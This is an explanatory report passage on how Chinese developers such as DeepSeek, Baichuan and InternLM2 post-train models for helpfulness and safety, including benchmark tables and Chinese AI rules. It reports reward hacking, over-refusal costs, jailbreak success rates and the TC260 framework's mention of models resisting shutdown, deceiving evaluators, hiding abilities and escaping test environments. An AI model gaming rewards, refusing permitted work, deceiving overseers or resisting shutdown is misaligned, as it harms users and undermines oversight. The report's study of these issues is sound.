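R1-Zero reasoned well but was unpleasant to use. It mixed Chinese and English, and its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to fix this:

1. It fine-tuned the V3 base model on thousands of long, readable examples of reasoning, a step it calls the cold start.
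2. It ran GRPO on reasoning problems with rule-based rewards, plus a reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the resulting model write new solutions, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned the base model on about 600,000 of them together with 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks.
4. It ran GRPO again on prompts of every kind, with rules for the checkable problems and reward models for the rest.

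DeepSeek thus used preference rewards only in the fourth and final stage. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later version covers R1, suggests that this order protected fragile reasoning skills until they were well established. Within that stage, DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. It had found that when it trained a model against the helpfulness reward model for too long, the reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, got worse.

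This last stage is the part of R1's training closest to Western alignment work, and it borrows from several strands of it. It uses separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, for which Anthropic had collected separate labels in 2022. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on pairs of answers that V3 had compared, so an AI supplied the preferences, as in Constitutional AI. V3's instructions, which contain no principle about harm, were to write its own answer first and then judge which answer in the pair was more helpful, relevant and concise.

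DeepSeek tested the model after each stage, which gives a rough idea of what each kind of reward contributed.

| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
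| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended answers) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (facts) | 66.4 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 |

The mathematics gains came from the rule-based rewards. R1-Zero, which was trained with no other rewards, scored within two points of the final model, R1, on AIME and beat it on another mathematics competition, CNMO 2024, by 88.1% to 78.8%. The second stage alone raised the AIME score by 15 points and hardly changed the AlpacaEval score.

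The final stage improved open-ended answers most, as one would expect from preference rewards. But it also included more reasoning problems, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of those rewards. DeepSeek calls this stage's gains in code and mathematics marginal, which fits AIME but not the 283-point rise on Codeforces.

Some of R1's 17-point gain on Arena-Hard may reflect the test's marking scheme more than what users want. V3 compared the answers for the helpfulness model using the instructions that Arena-Hard gives its own AI judge, so R1 trained indirectly on the marking scheme that DeepSeek then used to measure it. The improvement was not just an artefact, though, because in late January 2025 R1 also tied for first place in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers.

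### Training R1 to be harmless

To train the harmlessness reward model, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe according to its guidelines. In the reinforcement learning, it used 12,000 questions about harm, 7 or 8% of all the prompts. The harmlessness reward covered R1's visible reasoning as well as its final answer, while the helpfulness reward covered only the answer.

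DeepSeek described its safety training more specifically than Zhipu or Alibaba did for their assistants. It also labeled harm separately from helpfulness, which avoids the problem of Zhipu's single preference label. But DeepSeek did not publish its labeling guidelines.

The January report describes one drawback of safety training. R1 scored 63.7 on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while V3 scored 68.0. DeepSeek attributes the lower score mainly to R1 refusing certain questions after this training and says that R1 would otherwise have scored above 70, which implies an alignment tax of at least six points on that test. DeepSeek does not say which questions R1 refused, but a factual quiz should contain few requests for dangerous help, so the refusals may well have had more to do with sensitive subjects than with danger.

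DeepSeek found another small loss in performance when it trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the reward for using a single language. The reward kept the language consistent and did not change mathematics performance, but it slightly lowered the coding score. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer readable answers.

DeepSeek tested the model's capabilities before and after the final training stage, but it reports safety results only for the finished model. Readers therefore cannot tell from the DeepSeek-R1 paper how much the harmlessness reward improved the model's safety.

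### Safety with and without the filter

DeepSeek's own chat service supplements R1 with a separate risk control system. The system compares each user's message with a list of keywords and sends flagged conversations to V3, which checks them against 11 written safety standards. If the answer breaks one, the service can withdraw it. The standards cover discrimination, violence, illegal activity, privacy and medical advice, among other topics. They also require compliance with local policies and forbid teaching people to get around network restrictions.

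DeepSeek's filter resembles Constitutional AI in using a written list of rules and an AI judge, but it screens a finished model's output rather than training the model. DeepSeek published this list in full, although it had published none of the principles it used to train V3. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter, as with Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

DeepSeek reports that R1 with the filter averaged 95.0 out of 100 on six public safety benchmarks, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 94.6. Without the filter, R1 averaged 85.9. Four of the six scores come from HELM, a Stanford testing platform, so they are independent, but they are not very informative because every model compared scored above 92 on all four.

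The whole difference between the two averages comes from HarmBench, one of the other benchmarks, where R1 scored 89.3 with the filter and 35.0 without it. DeepSeek attributes this to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics. That can hardly be the whole explanation, since copyright is only one of the areas HarmBench covers. When only R1's final answer was scored, without its visible reasoning, the unfiltered score rose to 58.0. The reasoning evidently contained material that was not in the answer, even though the harmlessness reward had covered both.

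DeepSeek's internal safety test has 1,120 questions in Chinese and English across 28 categories of harm, and it uses GPT-4o to judge the answers. The researchers then combined the questions with jailbreak prompts. The results are percentages of all answers.

| Model | Unsafe | Refused | Unsafe under jailbreak | Refused under jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
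| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.8 | 5.4 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |

R1 and V3 share a base model, so the differences between them come from post-training. R1 had a dedicated stage of harmlessness training, yet without the filter it gave more unsafe answers than V3 to plain questions and more than twice as many to jailbreak prompts. The reasoning training may have made R1 more willing to follow elaborate instructions, or the fine-tuning may have weakened whatever caution V3 had learned. DeepSeek's experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

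With the filter, R1's rate of unsafe answers under jailbreak attacks fell to 4.3%, lower than that of any other company's model in the test. But the service did this by refusing 87.3% of the time, and these questions do not measure how often the filter blocks harmless requests.

DeepSeek describes R1's safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is about right for plain questions, where R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time and GPT-4o 22.0%, but not under jailbreak, where the rates were 85.9% and 30.4%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages R1, because the results for GPT-4o, Claude and o1 include any filters their companies use. But Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which is also an open-weight model, gave unsafe answers under jailbreak at about a third of R1's rate.

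DeepSeek's claim that R1 performs exceptionally well on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour is true only with the filter, when 6.6% of its answers were unsafe, against 14.1% for Claude. The model alone gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of these questions, the worst result of any model in the comparison.

DeepSeek also translated the test into 50 languages, and R1 scored 74.2% without the filter and 85.9% with it. A safe answer earns five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none, so a model that refused every question would score 80%, more than R1 did without the filter.

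DeepSeek was unusually candid in publishing these figures about its own product. It also warns that stronger reasoning can make dangerous plans more workable when a jailbreak succeeds, and that further fine-tuning can damage a public model's protections. It advises other developers who deploy R1 to add their own filter. DeepSeek also released six smaller models based on Qwen and Meta's Llama. It trained them to imitate R1's outputs using only supervised fine-tuning, without the harmlessness stage.

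### Early criticism of the safety training

In January 2025, months before these results came out, Parmar and Govindarajulu (2025) argued in *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* that DeepSeek relied too much on reinforcement learning to reduce harm. In their view, a model can learn to earn rewards for seeming harmless without being harmless, and what it learns about familiar kinds of harm may not carry over to new ones. They recommended combining reinforcement learning with supervised training on examples of safe behaviour. Both work at AIShield, an AI security business backed by Bosch.

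Their paper reviews the literature and DeepSeek's report and runs no experiments on R1. Some of their criticism does not apply to R1. They fault rule-based rewards for overlooking subtle harms and recommend neural reward models, but DeepSeek used rules to reward reasoning and already had a reward model for harmlessness. R1's training also already combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, though DeepSeek describes the cold-start examples as a way to improve readability, not safety.

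The critics' worry about unfamiliar attacks has held up better. R1's jailbreak results in the revised paper are what one would expect if its safety training did not generalise, although they don't show that supervised examples would have worked better. DeepSeek's advice to put R1 behind a filter matches one of the critics' recommendations, though the revised paper is not framed as a reply to them.

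### From R1 to V4

At the end of the revised paper, DeepSeek described reward hacking as an unsolved limitation of its approach. For tasks that no rule can grade, it used human-annotated examples and kept the reinforcement learning short. It hoped for a more robust reward model.

DeepSeek reportedly used a rubric-guided generative reward model for V4, which is a plausible attempt at a dependable reward for the tasks where R1 had none. It follows the direction of DeepSeek's 2025 work on judge models that write out their reasons. If the reward model remains reliable under longer training, DeepSeek could extend reinforcement learning from problems with answer keys to writing, advice and judgements about harm.

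*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's June report, claims that the model's largest version, at its highest reasoning setting, beats all earlier open models on reasoning benchmarks and matches the leading closed ones on many measures. V4.1-Flash followed in September, with a technical report subtitled "Pushing the limits of KV cache compression", according to the references in *RoboValue* (2026), a robotics benchmark. The KV cache is the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text. R1's safety figures can't be assumed to hold for the newer models, since V3's and R1's figures differed widely even though the two shared a base model.

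## Other Chinese developers, and which Western papers they cite

Smaller Chinese companies and university groups also worked from the American papers, and in 2023 and 2024 several published detailed accounts of how they trained their models. Their goals included better fiction and fewer harmful answers. The university groups also released code and data that companies could use.

### Getting PPO to work

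In 2023 the main obstacle to RLHF was that PPO runs often failed, and each failed run of a large model was expensive. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) tried to find out which details of PPO mattered. Most of them worked at Fudan University in Shanghai, and three worked at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The paper therefore shows that ByteDance took part in this research, but not how the company trains its own chatbots.

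They tested known tricks for stabilising PPO and watched how training responded. The reward was a poor guide, because a higher reward did not reliably mean that people liked the answers more. Answer length, drift from the starting model and perplexity (a measure of the model's uncertainty about its text) gave better warnings of trouble. One useful trick was to rescale each reward and cap it:

$$\tilde r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right)$$

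If rewards average 1 with a standard deviation of 2, an answer that scores 9 gets a rescaled reward of 4. A cap of $\delta = 1$ reduces that to 1, so a single greatly overrated answer cannot dominate the update.

The drift penalty mattered most. Anthropic had used a coefficient of 0.001 and seen little effect, but Zheng and colleagues used 0.05 and found the penalty critical for long runs. They combined the best tricks in a version called PPO-max and released the code with reward models in Chinese and English. They also found that skipping supervised fine-tuning severely damaged the model's command of language. DeepSeek later skipped that stage successfully with R1-Zero, though it had a much larger base model and rewarded answers that a program could check.

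Human annotators compared the PPO-max models with the fine-tuned models they came from. On English prompts about harm, they preferred the PPO-max model 62% of the time and the fine-tuned model 5%. On ordinary requests, they preferred the PPO-max model 44% of the time and the fine-tuned model 30%. The training targeted both helpfulness and harm, and unlike Zhipu's, the paper measures them separately. With GPT-4 as the judge, the English model lost to ChatGPT on 45% of harm prompts before PPO and 24% after, while the Chinese model's rate fell from 37% to 29%. Scores on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, fell after PPO, but mixing ordinary text prediction into the training limited the drop.

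The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners, describes a quick fix for reward hacking. If the model learned, say, to earn reward by ending every answer with a compliment, the team would pair answers from early in that round of PPO, before the habit appeared, with answers from late in the round, and train the reward model to prefer the early ones. The team found that 20 to 100 such pairs were enough to largely stop the reward model from rewarding a given trick. Human annotators also compared answers from different stages of training, which was slower but improved the reward model more generally.

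InternLM2's reward model learned from up to 2.4 million preference pairs, about ten times as many as Zhipu's. They covered fields such as dialogue, poetry, code and mathematics, where good answers look very different, so the team gave the reward model a separate instruction for each field. It also changed the loss to make easy pairs count for less:

$$L = -\big(1 - 2\max(0,\, P - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)^2 \log P$$

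Here $P$ is the probability that the reward model assigns to the human choice. When $P$ is 0.9, the usual loss of 0.105 shrinks to 0.004. When $P$ is 0.6, the loss shrinks only from 0.51 to 0.33. A pair that the model ranks incorrectly keeps its full loss.

The InternLM2 report does not list harm among the fields its preference pairs cover, so the model's RLHF seems to have been mainly about quality. Across five sets of exam questions, RLHF changed no score by more than 1.8 points in the 7-billion-parameter model or 0.9 points in the 20-billion-parameter one.

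The InternLM2 team got higher rewards when it initialized PPO's value model from the reward model instead of the fine-tuned model, while Zheng and colleagues found that both choices led to similar results. A developer that follows the published papers still has to work out such details itself.

### Principles from professional writers

AIWaves, a Chinese start-up that runs an AI-assisted writing platform, thought ordinary alignment was making models worse at prose. In *Weaver*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that general chatbots write predictably partly because most annotators are not professional writers and follow guidelines that require only helpful and harmless answers. The Weaver models have 1.8 to 34 billion parameters and specialise in fiction, articles, marketing and technical documents.

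AIWaves calls its method Constitutional DPO and credits Constitutional AI and DPO. Professional writers and editors wrote more than 200 principles, each with an example that follows it, an example that breaks it and an explanation. The company chose highly rated texts as the preferred answers. For each text, a GPT model identified the principle that best explained its quality, then rewrote the text to break that principle while changing as little else as possible.

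One principle for fiction requires a consistent perspective. If a lighthouse keeper narrates a story, the GPT model might break this principle by rewriting one paragraph from his wife's point of view. The original and the altered version then form a pair for ordinary DPO. AIWaves made 25,000 pairs this way.

The two texts differ mainly in one flaw, so Weaver can learn something fairly specific from each pair. Assuming that the original is better is also safer than asking a language model to judge literature. But GPT invented the flaws on request, as with the bad answers in Alibaba's constitutional feedback, and Weaver's own writing may have different ones. Almost all the principles printed in the paper are about quality. The closest to a principle about harm is that technical writers should avoid bias concerning gender, profession or region.

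On AIWaves' own benchmark of more than 1,000 Chinese writing tasks, with GPT-4 as the judge, the largest Weaver model scored 8.54 out of 10, GLM-4 scored 8.32 and GPT-4 scored 8.19. Weaver led on creativity but trailed both on relevance to the instructions. In a separate test, 44 professional writers and editors made 3,540 comparisons. Weaver's Elo rating, which is computed from wins and losses, was 1,576 and GLM-4's was 1,521, a gap that implies Weaver would beat GLM-4 about 58% of the time.

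These tests compare finished models, and no experiment in the evaluation separates the effect of Constitutional DPO from that of Weaver's extra pretraining on books and articles and its fine-tuning on 400,000 examples. A user study with five writers deserves little weight because Wang and colleagues put the productivity gain over GPT-4 at 47% in one place and at around threefold in another.

### Safety training at Baichuan

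The Beijing start-up Baichuan used DPO for safety within four months of the method's publication. *Baichuan 2* (2023) describes open-weight chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Ten specialists led 50 contract annotators, who produced 200,000 hostile prompts to attack an early version. Baichuan first applied DPO to particular weaknesses because the method needed little labelled data. It then ran PPO with one reward model that combined helpfulness and harmlessness. Baichuan took the reward model's loss function from InstructGPT, and its fine-tuning annotators followed principles that the report compares to those of Anthropic's Claude.

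Baichuan's results also show how much a reward model's accuracy depends on the pairs it is tested on. Its reward model agreed with the annotators on 54.5% of pairs where they were unsure and on 81.5% where one answer was significantly better. Zhipu's 65% is an average over pairs of unknown difficulty, so we can't use it to judge which company had the better reward model.

Baichuan compared the models before and after safety training and reports that harmlessness improved substantially while helpfulness remained largely unchanged. The comparison measures the effect of the whole procedure, so it does not show what DPO added to PPO.

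The company also built a test with 70,000 prompts in seven categories, expanded by machine from 1,400 human-written prompts. The scores below are percentages, and higher is safer.

| Category | Baichuan 2 (13B) | Meta's Llama 2 (13B) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive topics | 87.1 | 53.4 |
| Discrimination | 99.0 | 98.3 |
| Profanity | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Illegal or unethical content | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Physical health | 100.0 | 100.0 |
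| Mental health | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Financial privacy | 98.1 | 97.8 |

Baichuan's model leads by about 5 points on average, but the two models are almost tied without the first row, "sensitive topics." In a Chinese safety test, that category probably includes a good deal of politics, which Meta had no reason to handle according to Chinese rules. The result is better evidence that the model follows Baichuan's content policy than that it is safer in general.

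### A separate cost for harm

The safety dataset *BeaverTails* (2023) inspired Baichuan's test. The dataset's creators also contributed to *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University, 2023), a larger change to RLHF that keeps helpfulness and harm separate throughout training.

Annotators first mark each answer as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm. They then rank answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so they don't have to decide which quality matters more. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

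The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model $R$, and the harm rankings train a cost model $C$. Rankings alone give scores with no natural zero, so Dai and colleagues use the safe and unsafe labels to provide one. Unsafe answers should have a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost. The training objective is

$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

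where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and answers, and a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. In practice, the model learns to raise $R - \lambda C$, and the weight $\lambda$ changes during training. When the average cost is over the limit, $\lambda$ rises. When the model is safe enough, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

Suppose a dangerous answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while a refusal has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −2. The dangerous answer scores higher when $\lambda$ is 0.2 (2.6 to 0.9), but the refusal scores higher when $\lambda$ is 1 (2.5 to 1).

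The limit applies only to the average cost. Nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which satisfies the limit when $d$ is 0.5 even though one answer is very harmful. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to limit the cost of every answer but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. Later researchers have tried to tighten the limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee, while SafeDPO pursues a similar goal with supervised learning. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that handle images.

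Dai and colleagues tested their method on Alpaca-7B, a small chat model based on Meta's Llama. Over three rounds of training, the share of answers to their test prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model much more helpful. The drop was large partly because more than half of Alpaca's answers were harmful to begin with. The researchers also collected new attacks before the second and third rounds, so better data contributed to the drop along with the new objective.

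The Safe RLHF researchers' comparison with ordinary RLHF better isolates the effect of separating helpfulness from safety. They had annotators give a single overall preference for the answers from the first round. Agreement between annotators was 61.65%, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged these separately. Training on the single preference made the model more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights for the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none worked as well as the adjustable weight. These comparisons all used one small model and GPT-4 as the judge, but they suggest that Zhipu and Baichuan lost something by combining both aims in one reward.

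None of the commercial developers discussed so far reports training a product with Safe RLHF's cost limit. DeepSeek similarly used separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness in R1, but it describes no such limit. Peking University's data more clearly influenced company research, first through Baichuan's test and later in work with Tencent.

### Principles as an input

A conventional reward model learns one set of preferences and applies it everywhere, although a customer service bot may need short answers and a research assistant long ones. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model that reads a principle along with the prompt and candidate answers, then reasons in writing and ranks the answers. The first author did the work as an intern at Tencent's WeChat AI group, and three other authors are affiliated with the group. The paper does not describe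 how Tencent trains its products.

DeepSeek's judge writes its own principles for each question. Yu and colleagues object that people can reasonably rank the same answers differently, so the developer should state which criterion applies. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, used 150 for training and kept 50 for testing. Four commercial language models ranked the test answers, and people checked the rankings.

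The new reward model starts from Qwen3-8B, which ordered 71.3% of pairs correctly. After training with GRPO, it reached 81.9%, close to GPT-4.1 at 82.5%. A version without the principles scored 67.4%. GPT-4.1 was one of the four models that supplied the rankings, so the test somewhat favours it.

Those principles target quality. The researchers then used the same reward model for safety, with one detailed principle under which an assistant should refuse harmful requests, accept safe ones and offer gentle alternatives instead of blunt refusals. They trained another copy of Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts from Peking University's Safe RLHF data, without preference labels. The trained model rejected slightly fewer safe requests than before, kept a high refusal rate for unsafe ones and gave more constructive refusals.

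This method is closer to Constitutional AI than most of the Chinese methods described so far, since an AI judge applies a written principle about harm and its verdicts serve as the reward. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi chatbot, also scores answers against rubrics in Kimi K2 and its successors. Such scoring can serve quality or safety, depending on the criteria in the rubrics.

### Which papers they cite

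The table below is this reference's own count of citations in eleven documents from 2023 to 2025. These are reports and papers, discussed here or earlier, that describe training on preferences or written principles and cite at least one of the four Western papers. The list is not exhaustive. "Yes" means that the document cites the paper, "no" means that it does not, and a dash means that the answer is undetermined. "Probably" marks a reference to Bai and colleagues (2022) whose context fits the helpful-and-harmless study.

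| Document | InstructGPT | Helpful and harmless | Constitutional AI | DPO | Target of the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen Technical Report* | Yes | Yes | – | – | Mainly quality |
| Zheng and colleagues (Fudan, ByteDance) | Yes | Yes | – | – | Both |
| *Baichuan 2* | Yes | Probably | – | Yes | Both |
| Dai and colleagues (Peking University) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both, separately |
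| Wang and colleagues (AIWaves) | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Quality |
| *InternLM2 Technical Report* | Yes | Probably | – | – | Mainly quality |
| Hou and colleagues (Zhipu) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Yang and colleagues (Qwen2) | – | – | Yes | Yes | Both |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | No | – | Yes | No | Mainly quality |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Yes | – | – | – | Both |
| Yu and colleagues (Peking University, Tencent) | Yes | Yes | – | – | Depends on the principle |

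At least nine of the eleven developers cite InstructGPT, more than cite any other paper. Baichuan's later *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024) also cites the helpful-and-harmless study, which supports the "probably" in Baichuan's row.

At least five documents cite Anthropic's Constitutional AI, but only three of them describe using it in training. AIWaves used it to improve prose, and DeepSeek used it to judge open-ended answers. Only Alibaba names safety as an aim. Based on these descriptions, counting citations alone would greatly overstate the method's influence on Chinese safety training.

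The table has no column for OpenAI's later safety methods because most of these documents predate them. Deliberative alignment, from December 2024, trains a reasoning model to consult written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, also from 2024, use an AI grader to check whether an answer follows such rules. DeepSeek's rewards for R1-Zero are also called rule-based, but they mainly check mathematics and code.

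A developer that does not cite a paper may still have used its method, because methods also spread through software libraries, staff who change jobs, and other papers that cite the original. A count limited to research papers would also miss Claude's influence on *Baichuan 2*, which credits Claude itself for its annotation principles.

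## Chinese rules and safety commitments for model developers

A company that offers a chatbot to the public in China must keep certain content out of the chatbot's answers, and a national standard describes how to test for that content. More recently, officials have begun to address cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, mostly in documents that are voluntary or still in draft.

### What the content rules require

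The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued rules for generative AI services in 2023. According to *China moves to boost AI oversight with focus on safety, data protection* (Singh, 2025), providers must protect personal data, ensure that information is accurate and respect intellectual property. They must also uphold "core socialist values". An early draft applied that demand to all training data. According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, this would have set Chinese companies back by months because they could no longer have used text from the wider internet. Officials dropped the training data requirement. If a model learns from text that the censors would reject, its developer has to correct the results later, most obviously in post-training.

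The details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, not compulsory. But officials use it when they register and test services that can shape public opinion, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to follow it. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud helped draft it, along with Fudan and Peking universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

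The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups.

| Group | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Danger to health, defamation, privacy |
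| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Gross inaccuracy or useless answers in fields such as medicine |

Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control have no entries of their own. A bomb recipe would presumably count as terrorism or a danger to health.

Developers must reject a data source if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy", and filter what they keep. During training they must treat the safety of the model's output as one of the main measures of its quality. The standard suggests fine-tuning on examples labelled for safety. It also lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to fix problems that appear after launch.

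At least 90% of the sampled outputs must be free of all 31 risks. The threshold applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a company can't meet it just by adding a filter to an unsafe model. In DeepSeek's own test, which used different questions, about a quarter of R1's unfiltered answers to plain questions were unsafe, so the threshold could well make a developer change its training.

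However, the 90% rule protects only weakly against severe harm because it counts every failure equally. An answer that insults people from one province counts against a model as much as one that gives useful advice on poisoning someone.

For the tests, the standard's reference methods call for a keyword list and three sets of questions.

| Test material | Minimum size | What it covers | Updated |
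|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 10,000 | The 17 risks in the first two groups | Weekly |
| Content questions | 2,000 | All 31 risks | Monthly |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | The 17 risks in the first two groups | Monthly |
| Questions to answer | 500 | China's political system, history, beliefs and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, health and other topics | Monthly |

The content questions must include at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums total 850 and 280, so about three quarters of the compulsory questions concern core values or discrimination. The developer can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes.

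The last row of the table matters because the safety tests that Chinese developers publish often reward a model for refusing everything. Under the standard, models should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content.

### Using preference training for political limits

A Chinese annotator following the standard would mark refusal as the better answer to a request for instructions for making nerve gas and to a request for a speech in favour of Taiwan's independence. DPO would then treat a refusal that may save lives the same way as one that protects a government's territorial claim.

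Questions that the model must answer are harder to handle. If a student asks how China's legislature works, refusing counts against the model, but so does giving an answer that "harms the national image". A keyword filter helps little here, but preference training is well suited because it can teach a model which of two fluent answers to give. Western alignment methods may therefore be more useful for controlling political content than refusal rates suggest. This is an inference from the standard, since Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not published the safety labels that would confirm it.

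The two purposes are harder to separate because the rules use the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. A companion draft on training data uses the word to cover protecting people's physical safety, preventing disinformation and censoring criticism of Communist Party rule, according to the summary in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. A developer that reports progress on *anquan* could mean any of these.

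The standard contains one sound alignment practice. Developers must write separate annotation rules for safety and for ordinary tasks, and a second person must approve every safety label. Zhipu had combined safety with helpfulness in its labels for ChatGLM. It is unclear how far officials enforce such details. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

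### Voluntary commitments

American developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish frameworks that name dangerous capabilities in advance and set out what the company will do if a model acquires them. Chinese companies and institutes have signed or written several documents of this kind.

Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, defining when a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 report, from later in 2025, offers little evidence of compliance, and the safety evaluation it uses, SafetyBench, does not set such a limit.

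In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed general safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). These covered red-teaming and transparency about advanced models. The alliance organised another set, on AI agents, with 13 signatories in February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. It also runs security tests of cloud providers that host agents. Public evidence about individual companies is harder to find. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank that tests AI products, has usually published its results without naming the companies, so readers can't tell whether a company that did badly had signed the commitments.

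In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy based in Beijing and Singapore, published the most detailed Chinese counterpart to the American frameworks. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework covers loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. The laboratory has tested models against these lines, but the framework is a proposal with no signatories and binds no company.

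It may gain influence through Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director. In March 2026 TC260, the committee that drafts China's AI safety standards, put him in charge of a new working group on AI safety. At the group's first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI. China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes has no comparable role. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition that mainly represents China abroad and places no binding requirements on developers.

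### Loss of control enters the official framework

TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. The committee prepared it with research institutes and companies under the internet regulator's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes risks that the content standard leaves out, including that a model might obtain system access without permission, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or ignore a user's instructions. The framework refers to reports of models that refused to shut down, and of others that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. It also warns that insufficient "safety alignment" during training can leave a model without a real grasp of the safety rules, which Western alignment researchers have worried about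 for years.

The framework also states plainly that users can remove or weaken the safeguards of a downloaded open-weight model, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. Most Chinese developers have built their reputations on such models. Version 2.0 had also warned about misuse of open models, but it offered only a vague promise of better assessment, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) called unsatisfying.

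None of this has replaced political control. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), the new framework still covers illegal content that threatens the state's ideological security. It also classes foreign export controls as a supply-chain risk.

Companies do not have to follow it. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a yardstick that regulators can measure companies against. Stricter requirements are coming for AI agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that a May 2026 policy requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and that officials have begun drafting a mandatory safety standard.

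### The draft export controls

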